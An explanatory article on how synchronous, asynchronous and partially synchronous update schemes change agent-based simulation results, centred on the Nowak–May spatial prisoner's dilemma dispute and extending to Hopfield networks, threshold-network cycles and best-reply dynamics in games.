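# How update order and timing change the results of agent-based simulations

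## What does it mean to update agents together or one at a time?

An agent-based simulation is a computer program in which many agents each follow their own rules, and a researcher observes the collective pattern that results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023) notes that the agents may stand for people, institutions or even microorganisms. Researchers use these programs to ask how segregation, consensus or cooperation can arise without anyone organising it. Every such program needs an update scheme, which determines whether agents act all at once, one after another, or each on its own clock. The choice of scheme is often just a programming detail, but it changes some well-known results. The most famous of these, cooperation in a game on a grid, became the subject of a dispute in the early 1990s.

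An agent-based model represents each entity and each interaction individually, where other models would use an average or a single representative agent. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009) point out in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling* that most of these models are too complicated to solve mathematically, so the only way to learn what they do is to run them. A modeller therefore usually can't tell from the rules alone whether the timing of updates matters.

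An agent's state is whatever the program stores about it at a given time, such as an opinion, a location or a strategy. The local rule determines the agent's next state from its present state and the states of nearby agents. The time step is the unit by which the program advances its clock. The simplest example is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each hold one of a few states and update based only on their own state and those of nearby cells. Much of the early work on timing used cellular automata.

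### Two ways to apply the same rule

In synchronous updating, the program first works out every agent's next state from a stored copy of the old states, then writes in all the new states together. Asynchronous updating uses no stored copy. Each agent's change takes effect immediately, and the next agent to act sees it.

```
together:
    for each agent:  next  = rule(old states)
    for each agent:  state = next

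one at a time:
    for each agent, in some order:
        state = rule(current states)
```

Under the synchronous scheme, the processor still visits the agents in some order during the first loop, but that order does not affect the result. It can affect the result a great deal under the asynchronous scheme.

Suppose agent A starts at 0, agent B starts at 1, and each follows the rule "copy the other". If they update together, A reads 1 and B reads 0, so the pair goes from (0, 1) to (1, 0). They swap back on the next step and keep swapping for as long as the program runs. If A moves first, it copies B's 1. B then copies the 1 it already has, and the pair stays at (1, 1). If B moves first, they settle on 0 instead. Whether the agents ever agree therefore depends on whether they update together or in turn, and the value they agree on depends on which one moves first.

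### The schemes in use

Modellers have more than two options, because the next agent can be chosen in different ways when agents update one at a time, and some schemes fall between that and updating all agents together. The table lists the schemes relevant here, for N agents. A round, which physicists also call a generation or a Monte Carlo sweep, means N updates or the equivalent length of time.

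| Scheme | What the program does | Updates per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | Computes all next states from the old copy, then switches all agents | Exactly one per round |
| Fixed order | Runs through the agents in one sequence, which it keeps for the whole run | Exactly one per round |
| Random order each round | Shuffles the list, runs through it, shuffles again | Exactly one per round |
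| Random sequential | Draws one agent at random, updates it, puts it back in the pool, draws again | One per round on average |
| Partial synchrony | Gives each agent a chance α of updating in each step; those selected switch together | α per step on average |
| Independent random clocks | Lets each agent wait a random time, act, and wait again | One per unit of time on average, if the clocks run at rate 1 |
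| Event-driven | Computes when the next actual change will fall and jumps straight to it | Varies with the state of the system |

Different authors often use different terms for the same update scheme, as Fatès (2014) warns in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata*. Similar terms can also refer to different schemes. *Timing interactions in social simulations* (2013) uses "random asynchronous update" for a scheme in which each agent gets one turn per round only on average. In Nigel Gilbert's textbook on agent-based models, nearly the same phrase means a shuffled order, in which every agent gets exactly one turn. Radax and Rengs (2010), in *Timing matters*, also give it this meaning. They coined a useful general term, "activation regime", for the way a model activates its agents. In an asynchronous simulation, the regime covers which agents act, how often and in what order.

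A fixed order is the easiest scheme to program but the hardest to defend, because the agent at the top of the list always moves first and keeps any advantage or handicap of that position for the whole run. Shuffling the order spreads the positions among the agents. Radax and Rengs also describe a non-random scheme, due to Scott Page, in which the agent with the most to gain from acting goes first.

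### Drawing with and without replacement

A methods section that says only "agents act in random order" could mean that the program shuffles the agents or that it draws each one independently at random. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (2015), a formal description of a classic model of agents foraging on a landscape, explains that a program that reshuffles the agents each step picks every agent exactly once per step, while one that uses independent draws may miss an agent or pick it several times.

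Drawing agents at random with replacement leaves some out of each round, which a shuffled order does not. A given agent has probability 1 − 1/N of being missed on any one draw, and (1 − 1/N)^N of being missed on all N draws in a round. The latter is 35% for ten agents and 36.6% for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as N grows. In a large population, roughly 37% of agents do nothing in a given round, another 37% act once, 18% act twice and 8% act three times or more. On a grid of 99 by 99 cells, about 3,600 of the 9,801 agents do not act in the first round, and about 66 have still not acted after five.

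The gaps between an agent's turns also differ. Under shuffling, an agent that comes last in one round and first in the next acts twice in a row, while an agent that comes first and then last waits 2N − 1 draws, the longest possible gap. Under independent draws, the gap has no upper limit.

### Between together and in turn

Partial synchrony lies between updating agents together and updating them one at a time. At each step, every agent applies its rule with probability α, the synchrony rate, and otherwise keeps its current state. Setting α = 1 gives synchronous updating. As α shrinks, two agents update in the same step less often, and the scheme approaches one-at-a-time updating. The gap between an agent's updates is k steps with probability α(1 − α)^(k−1), and its average is 1/α steps.

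The two copying agents reach agreement in the first step in which exactly one of them acts. If each acts independently with probability α, the chance of that is 2α(1 − α) per step. Agreement takes two steps on average at α = 0.5, between five and six at 0.9, and about fifty at 0.99. The agents swap forever only when α is exactly 1.

A small α only approximates updating one at a time. With α = 1/N, a large population averages one update per step, but about 26% of steps still contain two or more. Fatès cautions that even rare simultaneous updates can change where a system ends up in the long run. In his example, every cell on a grid adopts the minority state of its neighbourhood. A mixed grid can become uniform if some cells update together, but never if they update strictly one at a time. *Dynamical Systems on Networks* (Porter and Gleeson, 2014) describes a scheme similar to the α scheme,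 in which the program picks a fraction f of the agents at each step and updates them together. Setting f = 1 makes updating synchronous, and setting f = 1/N updates one agent at a time.

Agents can be updated without time steps if each has an independent Poisson clock, which rings at random moments at a constant average rate, and acts when its clock rings. Szabó and Fáth (2007), in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, point out that the probability of two such clocks ringing at the same instant is zero. If all the clocks run at the same rate, every agent is equally likely to be next, whatever has happened before. The sequence of rings is therefore statistically the same as a series of random draws with replacement. The usual argument for random sequential updating is that real time is continuous and coincidences are negligible, so only the order of updates matters, and random draws can reproduce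 that order.

Fatès accepts that argument only where a change of state takes practically no time, as in radioactive decay. It doesn't apply to an agent that reads its surroundings, deliberates and acts later, since others may have moved in the meantime.

An event-driven simulation usually produces the same statistics as random clocks with less computation, because it avoids drawing agents that would not change. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method, the Gillespie algorithm. The program calculates the rate at which each agent would change given the current state, adds up the rates, and uses the total to draw a random waiting time until the next change. It then picks the agent that changes with a probability proportional to that agent's rate. In the copying pair, each agent changes at rate 1 while they disagree, so the first change comes after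 half a unit of time on average. Both rates then drop to zero and the run ends. When this method is too slow for a large system, programmers sometimes hold the rates constant for a short interval and let several agents change within it, which is faster but makes the updates partly synchronous.

### A prisoner's dilemma on a grid

Much of what follows uses the prisoner's dilemma as a test case. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player facing a cooperator earns more by defecting, and one facing a defector gains nothing by cooperating, yet two defectors earn less than two cooperators. Martin Nowak and Robert May, who put the game on a grid in 1992, reduced the payoffs to one adjustable number, b, called the temptation to defect. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns b, which is greater than 1, and the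 cooperator earns 0.

This game is a borderline prisoner's dilemma, because cooperating and defecting both give a payoff of 0 against a defector, whereas in a full prisoner's dilemma cooperating against a defector gives the lowest payoff. Szabó and Fáth report that Nowak and May found the same qualitative behaviour when they set the payoff for cooperating against a defector slightly below zero.

In the spatial prisoner's dilemma, the grid version of the game, each cell holds one player who sticks to either cooperating or defecting until the next update.

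1. Each player plays the game with all its neighbours, usually the eight surrounding cells, and adds up the payoffs. In many versions it also plays against itself, which gives a cooperator an extra point and a defector nothing.
2. Each player looks at its own total and its neighbours' totals and takes over the strategy of whoever scored highest.

Players have no memory and do not plan, but a player's next move depends on more than its immediate neighbours, because those neighbours' scores depend on their own neighbours. The move therefore depends on a five-by-five block of cells. A table listing every case would have 2^25 entries, about 33.6 million, according to *Mean-field interactions in evolutionary spatial games* (2021).

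Nowak and May had all players switch strategies at once. A modeller who updates players one at a time must also decide when to update their scores. Huberman and Glance (1993), in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, kept the scores continuously up to date, so that each player "awakens to see a slightly different world" from the one the previous player saw.

With self-play and b = 1.2, a single defector in a field of cooperators earns 8 × 1.2 = 9.6. Its eight neighbours earn 8 each, and cooperators further out earn 9. The defector has the highest score any of the eight can see, so if they all update together, they all defect. If they instead act in turn, with scores refreshed after every move, the first neighbour sees 9.6 and defects. The original defector now has one fewer cooperating neighbour, so its score drops to 8.4, and the new defector also earns 8.4. The next neighbour compares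 8.4 with the 9 of a cooperator on its far side and keeps cooperating, as do the other six. In a single round, the same rule and starting position therefore give eight new defectors when agents update together and one when they update in turn. The outcome of a whole run is a separate matter and depends on b.

Splitting a round into stages is a decision about timing. Radax and Rengs distinguish activation by agent, where one agent carries out all its rules before the next agent starts, from activation by rule, where all agents carry out the first rule before any starts the second. A model can shuffle the order of its agents at every stage and still make them all finish one stage before any starts the next.

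### When a schedule produces an artefact

Galán and colleagues divide a model's assumptions into core assumptions, which the modeller thinks matter for the model's purpose, and accessory assumptions, which aren't meant to represent anything but are needed for the program to run. An artefact is a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeller wrongly believes to be harmless. In their example, a model's main result appears on a grid of square cells but disappears on a hexagonal one. Debugging won't catch an artefact, because the code does what its developer intended and the mistake is in the developer's explanation of the result.

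A theory such as "people imitate their more successful neighbours" doesn't specify whether they do so simultaneously, but a program has to. Often the choice comes from the software. In NetLogo, a widely used simulation environment, the standard command for activating agents shuffles them first. Mesa's *Agent Activation*, a tutorial for a Python library, recommends shuffling unless the model specifically needs a fixed order. Radax and Rengs suspect that many modellers choose a schedule for programming convenience, or never consciously choose one.

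No default is safe for every model, and the specialists don't agree on which is best. Gilbert's textbook favours simulated synchrony. Radax and Rengs reject that advice for most social processes, which have no external clock, and they add a practical difficulty. In Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, households move to empty sites when too few of their neighbours are of their own colour. If all of them decide at once, two may pick the same site, and the modeller has to invent a tie-breaking rule with no counterpart in real life. (The Mesa tutorial, oddly, gives Schelling's model as a classic example of simultaneous activation.)

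Some real agents do act at the same time. Farmers harvest in the same season and many animals breed in the same weeks, so a modeller who updates them together is making a claim about the world that evidence could confirm or refute. Fatès considers the lack of a common clock in nature an incomplete argument for asynchronous updating, since every model leaves things out, and he would rather ask how well a result holds up when the update scheme changes. Both issues apply to Nowak and May's game, because its players switch strategies simultaneously and Nowak and May presented it as evidence about how cooperation can last.

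## Did cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma depend on a shared clock?

Cooperation depended on a shared clock only within a narrow range of payoffs, but that range includes the patterns that made the model famous. When the temptation to defect is lower, cooperators can survive on a grid whether or not the players update together. Researchers argued from 1992 to 1996 before working this out, and some later authors still report only one of the two findings.

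### Nowak and May's result

If every player can meet every other, defectors take over. Nowak and May gave players fixed neighbours instead, and cooperation lasted. *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) rebuilds their model for a textbook. Each player also plays against itself, defecting against a cooperator pays b = 1.85, and cooperators start on a random 90% of the cells. Clusters of both types expand, collide and break up, but the overall share of cooperators stays close to 0.318. Nowak and May found the same share from most starting positions.

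They also started from a single defector in the middle of a field of cooperators, which produces a symmetrical, constantly changing pattern, like a kaleidoscope. The first few steps are easy to work out by hand. With self-play and b = 1.85, the lone defector earns 8 × 1.85 = 14.8, while no cooperator can earn more than 9, so all eight neighbours defect. The block of nine then grows to a block of 25. In the third step, the defectors gain 20 cells around the corners of the block, but the middle cell of each side goes back to cooperating, which leaves 41 defectors. The pattern keeps changing because defectors win at corners, cooperators win along straight edges, and each side's gains create new corners and edges for the other.

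According to Huberman and Glance, Karl Sigmund took this finding as evidence that territoriality favours cooperation among organisms, and suggested that rules with some randomness would give similar results. The constant share of cooperators also raised the possibility of a universal constant for prisoner's dilemmas on a grid.

### Rerunning the grid one player at a time

Huberman and Glance repeated the single-defector experiment on a grid of 99 by 99 cells. With synchronous updating they got Nowak and May's pattern, which they show after 217 generations. They then started from the same grid and updated it asynchronously, in steps so short that at most one player could change in each. They chose the step length so that a generation took the same average time in both versions. Within about a hundred generations every player was defecting, and nothing changed after that.

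At b = 1.2, a lone defector stalls after converting one neighbour, but at b = 1.85 defection keeps spreading. After the first conversion, the two defectors each have seven cooperating neighbours and earn 12.95, well above the 9 that a cooperator can earn at most.

Huberman and Glance wrote that the grid always ended in defection if it started with at least one defector. The stalled defector at b = 1.2 suggests that this can't hold for every b, and Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, note that the experiment used only one value of the temptation. Huberman and Glance also argued more broadly that a shared clock is unrealistic, because people in most social settings act at different and unrelated times.

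### Why cooperators need to advance together

The difference between the two runs comes down to a few sums. The following calculation uses b = 1.85 with self-play.

On a long straight front with defectors on the left and cooperators on the right, each front defector has three cooperating neighbours, so it earns 3 × 1.85 = 5.55. The cooperator facing it has five cooperating neighbours and also plays itself, so it earns 6. Cooperators further back earn 9, but they aren't neighbours of the front defector, so it compares 5.55 with 6 and switches to cooperating. The front cooperator does have neighbours earning 9, and since they are cooperators, it keeps cooperating. If all cells update together, every front defector switches and the front moves one cell to the left.

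Now let just one of those defectors convert. The scores around it become:

```
                behind     old front    facing     further back
two above       D 0        D 5.55       C 6        C 9
one above       D 1.85     D 7.40       C 7        C 9
the convert     D 1.85     C 4          C 7        C 9
one below       D 1.85     D 7.40       C 7        C 9
two below       D 0        D 5.55       C 6        C 9
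```

The defectors directly above and below the convert now have a fourth cooperating neighbour, which raises their score to 7.4. The convert's cooperating neighbours earn 7, so at its next update it copies one of those defectors and goes back to defecting. Until then, the two defectors keep defecting because their own 7.4 is the highest score in their neighbourhoods. On a perfectly straight front, cooperators updated one at a time can therefore never complete a row.

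Defectors don't have this difficulty. Any defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 9.25, more than any cooperator on the grid. A defector at the corner of a square block of defectors has exactly five. If one of those neighbours converts alone, the new defector has at least five cooperating neighbours and can convert others in turn.

Defectors also benefit when a row of players switches to cooperation slightly out of step, because the defectors left behind are the ones best placed to break up the row. Suppose everyone in the front row switches except one player that misses its turn. That player now has five cooperating neighbors, one on each side and three in front, so it earns 9.25, and all five copy it at the next step.

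Fronts are rarely straight, and some irregularities help cooperators. If cooperators are one cell further forward on one side, the defector in the angle of this step earns 7.4 but has a cooperator neighbour earning 8. It converts, the step moves along by one cell, and the next defector is in the same position. Cooperators can fill a row this way without a shared clock. The sums therefore don't prove that defectors must take over the whole grid at b = 1.85. They show that cooperators, unlike defectors, need coordination for their main way of gaining ground, and the simulations show which effect is stronger.

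### Cooperation returned when scores were out of date

In another experiment, which accounts of the dispute usually leave out, Huberman and Glance kept the players updating one at a time but had them act on old scores instead of current ones, and cooperation came back. Longer delays produced more cooperation in the long run, and with delays of several generations the grid also took longer to settle. They describe this trend without giving figures.

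They tried delays because someone might defend synchronous updating as a stand-in for slow information. They also thought delay made biological sense, since the number of offspring an organism has now depends partly on its past encounters. They concluded that delayed systems have complicated behaviour of their own, which doesn't reduce to the synchronous case.

The scores along the straight front suggest why delay helps cooperation. Suppose players see scores from one generation ago. When one defector in the row switches to cooperation, players still see scores of 5.55 for its defecting neighbours and 6 for the cooperators opposite. It has no reason to switch back, and its neighbours will switch too if their turns come before the visible scores are updated. Under random draws, about 63% of the row gets a turn within one generation and about 95% within three, so a longer delay lets more of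 the row switch.

Under synchronous updating, all players switch at the same moment and act on scores from before the switch. Huberman and Glance's main experiment removed both conditions at once. The delay experiment restored old information without restoring simultaneous moves, and some cooperation returned. In that sense, cooperation depended on neighbours responding to a slightly earlier state of the grid, which a shared clock guarantees but is not strictly needed to produce.

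### Nowak and May's replies, and a second challenge

Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied in 1994. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates*, summarise the defence the three made in this and later papers. When the three examined the full range of b, the temptation to defect, they found cooperation under asynchronous updating for some values. Synchronous and asynchronous updating gave similar results for some values of b, but different results for b between 1.8 and 2. The three also argued that discrete time suits many organisms, which interact in one phase and reproduce in the next.

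The front calculation gives the same boundaries. With self-play, a whole row of cooperators can advance together if 6 > 3b, or b < 2. A lone convert to cooperation can hold its new position if 7 > 4b, or b < 1.75. A defector with five cooperating neighbours beats every cooperator only if 5b > 9, or b > 1.8. Between 1.8 and 2, cooperators on a straight front can therefore advance only together, while a single defector can advance alone. Below 1.75, a single cooperator can advance and hold its position, and the neighbours beside it will follow.

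Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May's *More Spatial Games* (1994) extended the model to continuous time, rules involving chance, and irregular arrangements of players. Cooperation could last if players gave more weight to their most successful neighbours. It could also last if cells surrounded by low scorers sometimes stayed empty for a generation, even when defectors had a very large payoff advantage. The 1994 defence therefore depended on particular rules and was narrower than a claim that space protects cooperation in general.

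Nowak later published a direct demonstration. Nowak (2006), in *Spatial Games*, starts with a block of nine cooperators in a world of defectors, updates one randomly chosen player at a time, and shows the cooperators spreading. This version has no self-play, which lowers all the boundaries, and it uses b = 1.59. A defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7.95 at that value, just short of the 8 that a fully surrounded cooperator earns. The demonstration therefore sits right at the edge of the range where defectors can't break out. (Nowak puts the range for kaleidoscopes without self-play at b between 1.6 and about 1.67, but the chapter's explanation compares the defectors' scores with 9 and 6, which are the figures for the version with self-play.)

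A second challenge appeared in *Nature* in 1996, from Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle. They kept Nowak and May's rules and added small imperfections. Izquierdo and colleagues set out three of them as exercises:

- With a small probability, a player makes an error and picks cooperation or defection at random.
- With a small probability, a player fails to update and keeps its old strategy.
- After the normal update, each cooperator has a small chance of cheating by switching to defection.

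Failing to update is a timing error, and it produces the stragglers described above. The other two errors have nothing to do with timing, but they hurt cooperators for a similar reason. They create both stray defectors and stray cooperators, but only the defectors spread. At b = 1.85, a stray defector among cooperators earns 14.8 and takes over all eight of its neighbours if they update together. A stray cooperator among defectors earns 1 from playing itself, while its neighbours earn 1.85 each, so it disappears at its next update.

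Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) replied on the next page of the journal, under the same title as the criticism, *Robustness of cooperation*. Izquierdo and colleagues cite this reply and those of 1994 to support the point that cooperation is much more robust at lower temptations. By then the two sides disagreed more about which values of b mattered than about what the simulations did.

### Changing one assumption at a time

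*Robustness and fragility*, the next chapter of the same textbook, reruns the model on an 81 by 81 grid and changes its assumptions one at a time. In the baseline, with b = 1.85, self-play, synchronous updating and no noise, about 32% of players cooperate. With asynchronous updating, no cooperation survives. The program shuffles the players each round, whereas Huberman and Glance picked them at random, so cooperation collapses under both schemes.

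One line in the asynchronous code makes a player's neighbours play again before the player compares scores, so that their scores are current. Without that line, the program would still update players one at a time, but they would act partly on old scores, and Huberman and Glance saw cooperation return under that condition. Two modellers could therefore both describe their updating as asynchronous and disagree about the result because only one of them included this step.

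Changes unrelated to timing harm cooperation just as much. Cooperation can't emerge if players don't play against themselves, or if the payoff for mutual defection is 0.1 instead of 0. In both cases, small clusters of cooperators survive if there are very many cooperators at the start, but they vanish with a little noise.

The same few scores account for these results, and the table gives them for the three versions with synchronous updating at b = 1.85 and for a version with a much lower temptation. The scores in the first two columns determine whether cooperators can advance along a straight front, and those in the last two determine whether defectors can break out at a corner.

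| Setting | Defector on a straight front | Cooperator facing it | Defector at a corner | Best-placed cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.85, self-play | 5.55 | 6 | 9.25 | 9 |
| b = 1.85, no self-play | 5.55 | 5 | 9.25 | 8 |
| b = 1.85, self-play, mutual defection pays 0.1 | 6.15 | 6 | 9.65 | 9 |
| b = 1.3, no self-play, mutual defection pays 0.1 | 4.4 | 5 | 6.8 | 8 |

In the original setting, cooperators along a straight front outscore the defectors facing them by 0.45 points. Removing self-play takes one point from each cooperator. Raising the payoff for mutual defection to 0.1 gives a front defector an extra 0.6, because it has five defecting neighbours and also plays itself. Either change puts the front defectors ahead, and any mutual-defection payoff above 0.075 would do the same. A front cooperator still has a cooperating neighbour behind it that scores 9, or 8 without self-play,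 so it doesn't defect, and the front freezes. This explains how clusters can survive without growing. If the payoff for mutual defection were above 0.575, a front defector would outscore even the cooperator with 9 points. Izquierdo and colleagues report that no clusters survive from 0.58 upwards.

Noise has a more gradual effect at first. When players choose at random 4% of the time, cooperation falls from about 32% to about 15%. At 5% noise it falls to about 3%, of which random choices alone account for 2.5 percentage points. At low noise the model has two long-lived states, one with mostly defectors and one where both types coexist, and cooperation is about 15% in the second. A run can switch between them, but this may take so long that the observed result depends on the starting mix. Sigmund's suggestion that chance would make little difference is wrong at this temptation value.

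The chapter then sets b to 1.3 and applies all four changes at once: 5% noise, no self-play, asynchronous updating, and a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection. From a start with 25% cooperators, cooperation grows and stays above 50%. The last row of the table shows the wider margins. Cooperators along the front outscore defectors by 0.6 points, and defectors at corners score 1.2 points less than the best-placed cooperator. A player that switches to cooperation alone also stays a cooperator, because the defectors beside it earn 5.6 and its cooperating neighbors earn 6.

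### How many players have to keep step

Cooperation at b = 1.85 doesn't need perfect synchrony. Izquierdo and colleagues cite Mukherji, Rajan and Slagle's finding that cooperation ends when about 15% of players are out of sync. Saif and Gade measured the threshold more precisely, at b = 1.83 with self-play. They gave every player the same probability α of updating in each step and started with 70% cooperators.

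As Saif and Gade lowered α, the share of cooperators dropped suddenly from a substantial level to zero. On a grid of 60 by 60 cells, cooperation lasted only if α was at least about 0.9. This threshold depended on the size of the grid, and they estimated it at 0.868 for an infinitely large one. So the population could tolerate about 13% of players missing each update, close to the earlier figure of 15%. Varying the initial share of defectors from 10% to 50% didn't change the final states.

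Just below the boundary, cooperators and defectors coexisted for a very long time, in some runs more than a million steps, before the cooperators died out. A researcher who stopped such a run after a few thousand generations would record lasting cooperation. Any version with chance in it raises the question of how long cooperation must survive to count as lasting. Nowak points out that these versions must eventually end with all players cooperating or all defecting, although in most cases this would take longer than the lifetime of the universe.

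Saif and Gade also tested whether the patterns remained chaotic, meaning that a small change spreads. They made two copies of a settled grid, altered a few cells in one, and updated the same players in both. With full synchrony, the difference spread over a large part of the grid. It died out when α was below a certain value. That value was very close to the one below which cooperation disappeared, so at this temptation the shifting patterns and cooperation were lost at nearly the same α.

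### What each side got right

Two more recent papers sum up the dispute in opposite ways. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024) presents Huberman and Glance's work as an exemplary replication that exposed the patterns as "simple artefacts" of synchronous updating. Durrett (2014), in *Spatial evolutionary games with small selection coefficients*, writes that Huberman and Glance suspected an artefact but that later work found the same phenomena with asynchronous updating. The patterns did depend on synchronous updating, as the 2024 paper says, but Durrett is right that cooperation survived without it.

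Huberman and Glance were right that the kaleidoscopes and the 0.318 are specific to the synchronous model. Nowak has since agreed about the kaleidoscopes, writing that they can't occur under rules that involve chance because such rules don't preserve symmetry. The 0.318 isn't a universal constant either, since changing one payoff by 0.1 removes the cooperation it was supposed to describe. However, Huberman and Glance went too far in treating one value of the temptation payoff as representative. Roca and colleagues compared synchronous and asynchronous updating across many games and found mostly similar results, but Huberman and Glance's game fell in a region where the results differed.

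Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that cooperators on a grid can survive without a shared clock. The run at b = 1.3 is better evidence for this than the original experiment, because cooperation survives four changes that each destroy or nearly destroy it at b = 1.85. But the run supports a more modest claim than the one that attracted attention in 1992, because the temptation to defect is much weaker at 1.3 and the players still copy whichever neighbour scored highest. Izquierdo and colleagues single out that copying rule as very important for cooperation.

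## Why can the same rules give different outcomes under different timing?

On a grid of defectors, every player earns nothing and sees only neighbours that earn nothing, so no player changes strategy, whether the players update together, in turn or on separate clocks. More generally, the states in which a deterministic simulation can come to rest are the same under any timing, but timing can change which of them a run reaches, how long the run takes, and whether it comes to rest at all.

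If no agent's rule would change its state, the simulation is at rest, because nothing changes whichever agents the program picks. The reverse also holds for any update scheme that gives every agent a turn. If the rules would change some agents' states, the first of those agents to act will change, so the simulation was not at rest. A modeller can therefore look for rest states before choosing an update scheme.

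The argument applies when agents react to the current state. If they react to old information, as in Huberman and Glance's delay experiment, the state must also have stayed unchanged long enough for the old information to match the new. If the rules involve chance, a state is at rest only when every possible change has probability zero.

The argument doesn't apply to patterns that keep changing, such as Nowak and May's kaleidoscopes, where players keep switching between cooperation and defection. Universal defection was a rest state of their synchronous model, but their runs didn't reach it.

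### Where a run ends and how fast

The two copying agents could agree only if they acted at different times. A small change to the rule reverses this. Suppose A holds opinion 0, B holds opinion 1, and each moves to the average of the two. If they update together, both move to 0.5 and agree after one step.

If they take turns and A goes first, A moves to 0.5, B to 0.75, A to 0.625, and so on. The gap halves with every move but never closes, and both opinions approach 2/3. If B goes first, they approach 1/3. Under all of these schemes, agents that agree no longer change their opinions, but the timing determines which shared opinion they approach and whether they reach it exactly.

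### Energy functions and two-step cycles

For one large class of rules, updating agents one at a time always leads to a state that no longer changes. Hopfield (1982) used such a rule in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* to model memory with a network of simplified neurons. In the version that *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* presents, each neuron i is either firing (x_i = 1) or silent (x_i = −1), and J_ij is the strength of neuron j's influence on it. The program picks a neuron at random, adds up its inputs, and sets its state to the sign of the total.

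```
input to neuron i:  h_i = sum over j of J_ij x_j
energy:             E   = −½ × sum over i and j of J_ij x_i x_j
```

The energy is a score for the whole network. It is low when neurons that push each other towards the same state are in the same state. If a neuron changes to match the sign of its input, only the energy terms that involve it change, and the energy falls by 2|h_i|. The network has finitely many states and every change lowers the energy, so the changes must stop.

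This works only if influence is symmetric (J_ij = J_ji). Each pair of neurons then shares one term in the energy, so a change that lowers the energy for one neuron can't raise the total through the other. If agent A instead copies B while B does the opposite of A, the two have no stable state and keep changing forever, even when they take turns updating.

The argument also fails under simultaneous updating. For the copying pair, the energy is −x_A x_B. When the two disagree, a change by either one alone would lower the energy by 2. If both change at once, they still disagree and the energy stays the same.

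Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos proved in 1981 that this kind of alternation is the worst that can happen. If agents follow threshold rules with symmetric influence and all update together, they end either at rest or in a cycle of two steps. The original proof appeared only in French, and Kuhlman, Mortveit and colleagues (2012), in *Bifurcations in Boolean Networks*, give a condensed English version. It assumes a longer cycle and derives a contradiction. A shorter argument uses an energy that compares each state with the one before it:

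```
L(t)          = − sum over i and j of J_ij x_i(t) x_j(t−1)
L(t+1) − L(t) = − sum over i of [x_i(t+1) − x_i(t−1)] × h_i(t)
```

Each agent's next state has the sign of its input h_i(t). Assuming no input is exactly zero, an agent's term lowers L whenever its next state differs from its state two steps earlier. L can't fall forever, so eventually every agent's next state equals its state two steps earlier. The system then either stays fixed or alternates between two states.

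Schemes between the two extremes can also be safe. *Del Loa al Sena*, a set of lecture slides by Goles, gives a condition for updating agents in groups, where all the agents in a group act together. The simplest way to satisfy it is to form groups whose members don't influence each other. On a chessboard where each cell reacts only to the four cells that share an edge with it, a program can update all the black cells together and then all the white ones. No cell reacts to another that is changing at the same moment, so the energy still falls.

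The spatial prisoner's dilemma lies outside this theory, because copying the neighbour with the highest score is not a threshold rule with symmetric influence.

### When taking turns produces the longer cycle

Goles adds the condition that, when agents update in turn, no agent may have a negative influence on itself. Kuhlman and colleagues show what happens without this condition, using agents that are off (0) or on (1) and have one threshold for switching on and another for switching off. In one of their examples, the agents stand in a ring, and each changes its state if either neighbour differs from it. An agent that is off needs only one neighbour on to switch on, but an agent that is on needs both neighbours on to stay on. Being on therefore raises the number of "on" neighbours an agent needs, which is a negative influence on itself.

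Here are the results for five agents from the same starting state. Each arrow stands for one full round, and agents that take turns go from left to right.

```
in turn:   00010 → 00100 → 01000 → 10001 → 00010 → ...
together:  00010 → 00101 → 11010 → 00101 → ...
```

The agents that take turns repeat a cycle of four rounds, while those that update together alternate between two states. In a ring of n agents, the turn-taking cycle lasts n − 1 rounds, so adding agents can make it arbitrarily long.

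Kuhlman and colleagues proved that the effect of timing depends on the gap between the switching-on and switching-off thresholds, which are compared with counts that include the agent itself. If the switching-off threshold exceeds the switching-on threshold by less than two, updating in a fixed order always leads to an unchanging state. If the gap is two or more, the same updating can produce long cycles. Synchronous updating never produces a cycle longer than two steps, whatever the gap. Donoso-Leiva, Goles and colleagues compared five update schemes on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-state cells that each react to themselves and their two nearest neighbours. Some of these rules also behave in more complex ways under a broader class of schemes.

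### Best replies in games

Game theory has similar results. A player's best reply is the choice with the highest payoff given what the others are doing now. A Nash equilibrium is a state in which nobody can gain by changing alone. If players switch only when they gain by it, the Nash equilibria are exactly the rest states, so timing can't create or remove a rest state.

Simultaneous updating can prevent players from reaching an equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to meet, and each goes to the café where the other went yesterday. If they start at different cafés, they swap cafés every day and never meet.

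The same thing can happen to a crowd whose members want to avoid each other. Suppose 60 drivers start on road A and 40 on road B, and everyone prefers the emptier road. If they all choose again at the same time, the 60 on A move to B and the 40 on B stay, so all 100 end up on B. The next day they all move to A, and they keep switching back and forth. If they choose one at a time, ten drivers move from A to B and the traffic splits evenly.

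Both examples are potential games, which means that a single function, the potential, rises by exactly the amount a player gains when only that player changes strategy. When players take turns making best replies, each change raises the potential, until nobody can gain by changing alone. When players reply simultaneously, each calculates its gain as if the others will stay put, but the others may change too, so the potential may not rise.

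### Which equilibrium does noisy learning select?

Many games have several equilibria, and economists have used noise to predict which one players will settle on. In logit learning, a player picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/T), where T is the amount of noise, so mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer. If players in a potential game revise their choices one at a time, with each player drawn at random, the share of time they spend in a state is proportional to e^(potential/T). As the noise shrinks, they spend nearly all their time where the potential is highest.

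In *The Logit-Response Dynamics*, Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Nick Netzer (2010) found that this prediction can fail when several players may revise at the same time.

Suppose each of the two friends goes to the wrong café with a small probability ε when choosing. If only one friend chooses at a time, they are apart a fraction ε of the time. If both choose together, they switch between meeting and missing each other from one day to the next only when exactly one of them makes a mistake. The switch is equally likely in either direction, so in the long run they are apart half the time, however small ε is.

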